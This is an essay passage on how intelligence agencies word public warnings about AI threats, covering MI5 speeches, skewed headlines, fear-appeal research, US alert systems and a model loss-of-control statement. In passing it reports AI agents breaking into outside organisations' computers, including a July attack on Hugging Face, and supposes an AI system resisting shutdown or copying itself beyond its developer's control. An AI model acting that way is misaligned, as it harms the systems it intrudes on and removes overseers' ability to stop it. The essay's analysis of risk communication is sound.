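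These remarks are less calming than they seem. The speaker said he is hard to alarm and then described a danger, which implies that it alarmed him. He also didn't say which Hollywood scenarios he was ruling out, though several films are about AI that evades human control. His efforts didn't persuade everyone. Adler (2026) wrote in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that the 2026 speech "read like the script of a spy movie".

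His wording is more helpful, because an attentive listener can tell what is happening, what people have attempted and what is only possible. In the 2026 passages that LBC printed, he said that AI is "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. He also said that MI5 has caught terrorists "seeking to exploit" AI, which means they tried to use it, though it may not have helped them. He described the bioweapons threat as "not yet realised", and later called the spread of dangerous knowledge "not yet manifest".

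McCallum also usually says who or what poses the threat. In 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve cyber attacks. He distinguished both from "non-human, autonomous AI systems". This is good practice because "the AI threat" could mean any of the three.

### What the headlines dropped

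AI was missing from some of the main headlines about the 2025 speech, including Reuters' *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025) and the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. The BBC reported McCallum's view that AI brings immense benefits but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential for harm. That sentence omits autonomous systems, the new part of his warning. The Independent did put "out-of-control AI" in its headline.

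More editors led with AI in 2026, but not all did. The Gibraltar Chronicle's *MI5 chief says ‘true whole-of-society effort’ needed to counter terror threats* has much the same text as LBC's article, but its paragraphs are reordered so that it opens with national resilience instead of bioweapons.

Several reporters also changed the meaning of what McCallum said:

- He was concerned about guardrails that "do not function as intended". CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) turned this into a concern that governments might not enact guardrails effectively.
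- He said that AI could generate new pathogens. In Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), terrorists create them.
- He said terrorists were seeking to exploit AI. CNA reported that they were using it.
- Adevărul's *Șeful MI5, avertisment care dă fiori*, a Romanian article, kept "not yet realised" but translated "a capability uplift" as a significant increase in capability.
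- Gândul's *Șeful MI5 avertizează că teroriștii ar putea obține arme biologice*, also Romanian, linked the new assessment centre to fears that a superintelligence could endanger all humanity. McCallum had said its job was to separate bluster from reality.

The Russian state broadcaster Vesti had an obvious reason to be selective in covering McCallum's speech, in which he called Russia "aggressor number one". Its report, *Глава британской MI5 заявил о росте угроз безопасности из-за ИИ* (Шафирко, 2026), had a headline about growing threats from AI.

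| Outlet or author | What the headline claims | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| LBC | AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail | The threat is "not yet realised" |
| CNA | AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons | The threat is "not yet realised" |
| CNN | AI "supercharges rising threats" | He used the word about a cyber contest, in which defenders also benefit |
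| Khanna | AI poses "grave" risks to national security | Which risks are present and which are only possible |
| Reuters | AI is a threat like Iran, Russia and terrorists | Who would be using the AI |
| Adevărul | A chilling warning that AI could put bioweapons in terrorists' hands | The threat is "not yet realised" and depends on guardrails failing |
| Шафирко | Threats to security are growing because of AI | Russia |
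| Gibraltar Chronicle | All of society must help to counter terror threats | AI |

Most of these headlines are defensible, since nobody can fit every qualification into a dozen words. But Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues found in experiments that misleading headlines shape what people take from an article even when the text is accurate (*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, 2014). McCallum could have made his main qualification harder to lose. He put "not yet realised" at the start of a long sentence, where an editor can cut it without changing the rest. A short sentence such as "Nobody has used AI to make a biological weapon" would have been easier to quote.

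### What public versions leave out

Agencies leave out their sources because a detail that only a few people knew could identify an informant. In 2025 McCallum said he couldn't list MI5's most recent disruptions of Russian plots. Readers therefore have to trust the agency, and some don't. In *Spook season with McCallum*, a comment on his 2024 speech, the left-wing newspaper Morning Star says sarcastically that the evidence is "of course, too sensitive to share" and accuses the security services of having publicised bogus evidence before.

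MI5 could answer part of this criticism by publishing totals, which would be unlikely to expose anyone. McCallum said in 2025 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020, and that the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35% in a year. He gave no such figure for AI, so the public can't tell whether MI5 has caught a few terrorists trying to use it or hundreds.

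Agencies also leave out technical detail that could help an attacker. This matters little to the public, but it prevents specialists from checking whether the danger is plausible and which stage of making a weapon it concerns. Even experts who have all the details may disagree about what to withhold. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to remove the methods from papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The following March, after the researchers had revised the papers, the board supported publishing both, though its vote on one was 12 to 6. An agency could partly make up for the missing detail by letting independent experts with security clearance read the full assessment and say publicly whether they agree with it.

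The third omission is the likelihood. MI5 may not have an estimate for AI-assisted bioweapons, or may fear that people would misread one. Officials do give likelihoods for other threats. CNN reports that McCallum said in the same speech that a terrorist attack was "highly likely", and CNA reports that Burnham had used those words the day before about Iran's role in a scare at a British airbase. Without a likelihood for AI, readers can't compare the danger with others or tell whether MI5 has become more worried since the previous year. If MI5 can't estimate the likelihood, it would help to say so.

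### What research says about warnings

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. If that effect applied to a single normally distributed measure, a random person who saw the message would score higher than one who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

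Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they told people that they could do something about the danger (0.43, against 0.21). The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. But many of the studies were about personal choices, such as quitting smoking, and few members of the public can do much about an engineered pathogen or an escaped AI system. Agencies therefore have a stronger case for addressing urgent warnings to developers, laboratories and hospitals, which can act on them.

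Officials may be able to admit uncertainty without looking incompetent. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some people read a plain figure, such as an unemployment total, while others also saw a numerical range or a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The experiments concerned facts about the present, so the result may not hold for forecasts of a catastrophe.

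False alarms can also make people less likely to heed later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. After allowing for other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths, presumably because people in those areas had become less willing to take shelter.

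This is a serious problem for anyone warning about rare events. Suppose an agency warns of ten unrelated dangers and correctly gives each a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The public will then probably remember ten false alarms, though the agency made no mistake. Publishing the odds could help. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

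Some critics object instead that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments, in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

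This is good evidence against the objection as it applies to individual readers. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and money. The House Intelligence Committee described how counter-terrorism displaced work on hostile states, which suggests that focusing on one danger can reduce an agency's work on another, even if the public can worry about both.

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

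In March 2002, the Bush administration in the United States introduced a terrorism alert system with five colours, rising from green for low risk through blue, yellow and orange to red. Officials never lowered the national level below yellow. They raised it to orange several times, often with vague warnings that gave the public little information about the reason or what to do.

The advice officials did give could make things worse. In February 2003, with the US terror alert level at orange, they suggested that households keep duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical or biological attack. Shops sold out, and comedians joked about it for weeks. The advice was specific, but few people believed it would protect them.

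The alerts also looked political. Willer's *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004) found that President Bush's approval rose by an average of about 2.75 percentage points after a warning. This doesn't show that anyone issued a warning to raise his approval, but it gave people reason to wonder whether someone had. Shapiro and Cohen's *Color Bind* (2007) argued that the system failed because it gave people too little information to justify costly precautions and too little reason to trust the government's judgement.

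A 2009 review found that the public had little confidence in the colour-coded terrorism alert system, and the Department of Homeland Security replaced it in April 2011. The new alerts describe a specific threat, recommend actions and expire on a stated date unless the department renews them. They improved on the colours, but the department set the threshold for issuing them too high. By December 2015 it had not issued any, even after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and it added bulletins to describe general trends. An AI threat level would probably have the same problems as the colours, since officials would seldom dare to lower it and the public wouldn't know what to do when it rose.

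### False reassurance

Agencies that fear causing alarm can reassure the public too much. After cattle in Britain began to die of BSE, or "mad cow disease", in the 1980s, ministers repeatedly told people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The human form of the disease has killed about 180 people in Britain.

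The official inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk to humans was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. But the inquiry judged that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake", because people felt betrayed in 1996 and became less willing to trust the government about other risks.

This could easily happen again with AI. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were probably responsible. If an official had assured the public that week that no AI agents had attacked a real company, the assurance would have been false, and the official would not have known. It would have been safer to say that the government knew of no such attack, but relied on developers to report one and might not hear of it for some time.

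### Who decides what Americans hear about AI?

Careful wording does not help if agencies stop publishing their findings. In August 2026, members of Congress began to ask why CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 8 November 2026). The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

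Critics told the Associated Press they worried that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that someone might soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The centre is in a weak position to resist such pressure. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before him lost the job within days. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

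The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement didn't confirm or deny the reporting arrangement.

There is also a reasonable case for closer ties, since a small centre that has the president's attention might gain influence, and perhaps money. But it could brief the White House and still publish, so closer ties don't explain why it has stopped releasing test results. If CAISSI starts releasing them again, including some that embarrass large developers, the worry about its independence will look exaggerated. Until then, the American public has to rely more on the developers' own reports and on tests by the British institute.

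Jay Clayton's two jobs are a further concern because they could conflict. As director of national intelligence, he oversees what the agencies say about the dangers of AI. He also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump said would keep the United States dominant in AI. Clayton may manage both roles honestly, but a warning that slowed American developers would make his second job harder. McCallum's centre, by contrast, is supposed to describe threats and leave the response to ministers.

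The American agencies' joint assessments also have problems. In *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, a Reuters report of 3 November, Banco and Landay (2026) cite two US officials who said the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which led work on the March 2026 threat assessment. The fuller text in NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* dates the change to 2025 and adds that the CIA still shared intelligence with the council and worked with it on some reports.

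Reuters had reported the dispute months earlier. According to Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*, the CIA accused a task force set up by Gabbard of bypassing the usual rules on sharing and declassifying intelligence, while ODNI officials said the CIA had blocked the group's access. The administration had also forced out the council's acting chair in 2025, as RUSI's *The War on American Intelligence* recounts.

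The agencies dispute how serious the damage is. A CIA spokesperson told Reuters that the CIA "participates fully" in assessments through the council and in the president's daily brief, and an ODNI official said the council's output was close to its historical trend. In another version of the story, excerpted by Drudge Retort, one US intelligence official said the CIA had begun to co-write some assessments again in recent months.

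Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts also now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances to keep quiet. She has relevant experience as a former CIA analyst, but also a grievance, since she says the administration fired her.

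None of these officials said that analysts were avoiding AI in particular. But the March 2026 assessment appeared after the CIA had stepped back, and the public can't tell how much the CIA contributed to the passages on AI. A shortage of contributors, or caution about a technology the president favours, could help explain why those passages are so short. ODNI could clear up some of this by stating which agencies wrote each section and whether any dissented.

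### One statement, written badly and well

Suppose an agency wants to tell the public about loss of control. Both of these statements are invented, including the likelihood. The first is bad:

> AI could soon escape human control, with catastrophic consequences, and experts are deeply worried. There is no evidence that any AI system has done so yet. The public can be reassured that we are monitoring this closely, but should remain vigilant.

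The second is much better:

> We know of no AI system that people have been unable to shut down. We would probably have heard of one, but we depend on developers to tell us. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers several times, and people regained control each time. There is a remote chance (less than 5%) that by the end of 2027 an AI system will keep running for 30 days despite a government's efforts to stop it. Our confidence in this estimate is low because there are no past cases. We cannot yet give a useful estimate for the next ten years. Most people do not need to do anything. We advise organisations that use AI agents to limit what the agents can access and to report any that break out of those limits. We have not explained how the agents broke in, because others could copy their methods. Independent experts have read the full assessment and will publish their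 opinion of it. We will update this statement by 30 June 2027, or sooner if an AI system copies itself to computers its developer does not control.

The second statement opens with what has happened, so that a journalist who quotes only the first paragraph will not leave readers thinking that an AI system is already beyond control. It replaces "no evidence" with an account of what the agency would expect to hear and from whom. It mentions the 2026 incidents because people may have read about them, and leaving them out would look evasive.

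This version replaces "could soon" with a percentage and a date, and "escape human control" with an event that people could recognise if it happened. An agency with good grounds for a figure narrower than "less than 5%" should give it. The confidence rating has its own sentence so that readers don't mistake "low confidence" for "low chance". Stating that there is no ten-year estimate keeps readers from treating a short-term judgement as a promise about the 2030s.

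The second statement leaves out the worried experts because the first doesn't say who they are, how many there are or what they think will happen. It also leaves out "catastrophic consequences" because the agency has estimated only how likely an AI system is to stay out of control, and a system that did so might cause little damage. If the agency has also assessed the damage, it should add a separate judgement about that.

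Like the colour-coded alerts, "Remain vigilant" worries people without giving them anything to do about it. In the new version, the agency tells most readers that they needn't act and gives specific advice to those who can. It also acknowledges what it has withheld and offers an outside check in place of "we are monitoring the situation closely", which nobody could verify. The update date keeps the warning from staying in place for years after the evidence has changed, and the named trigger lets readers know which news should worry them before then.
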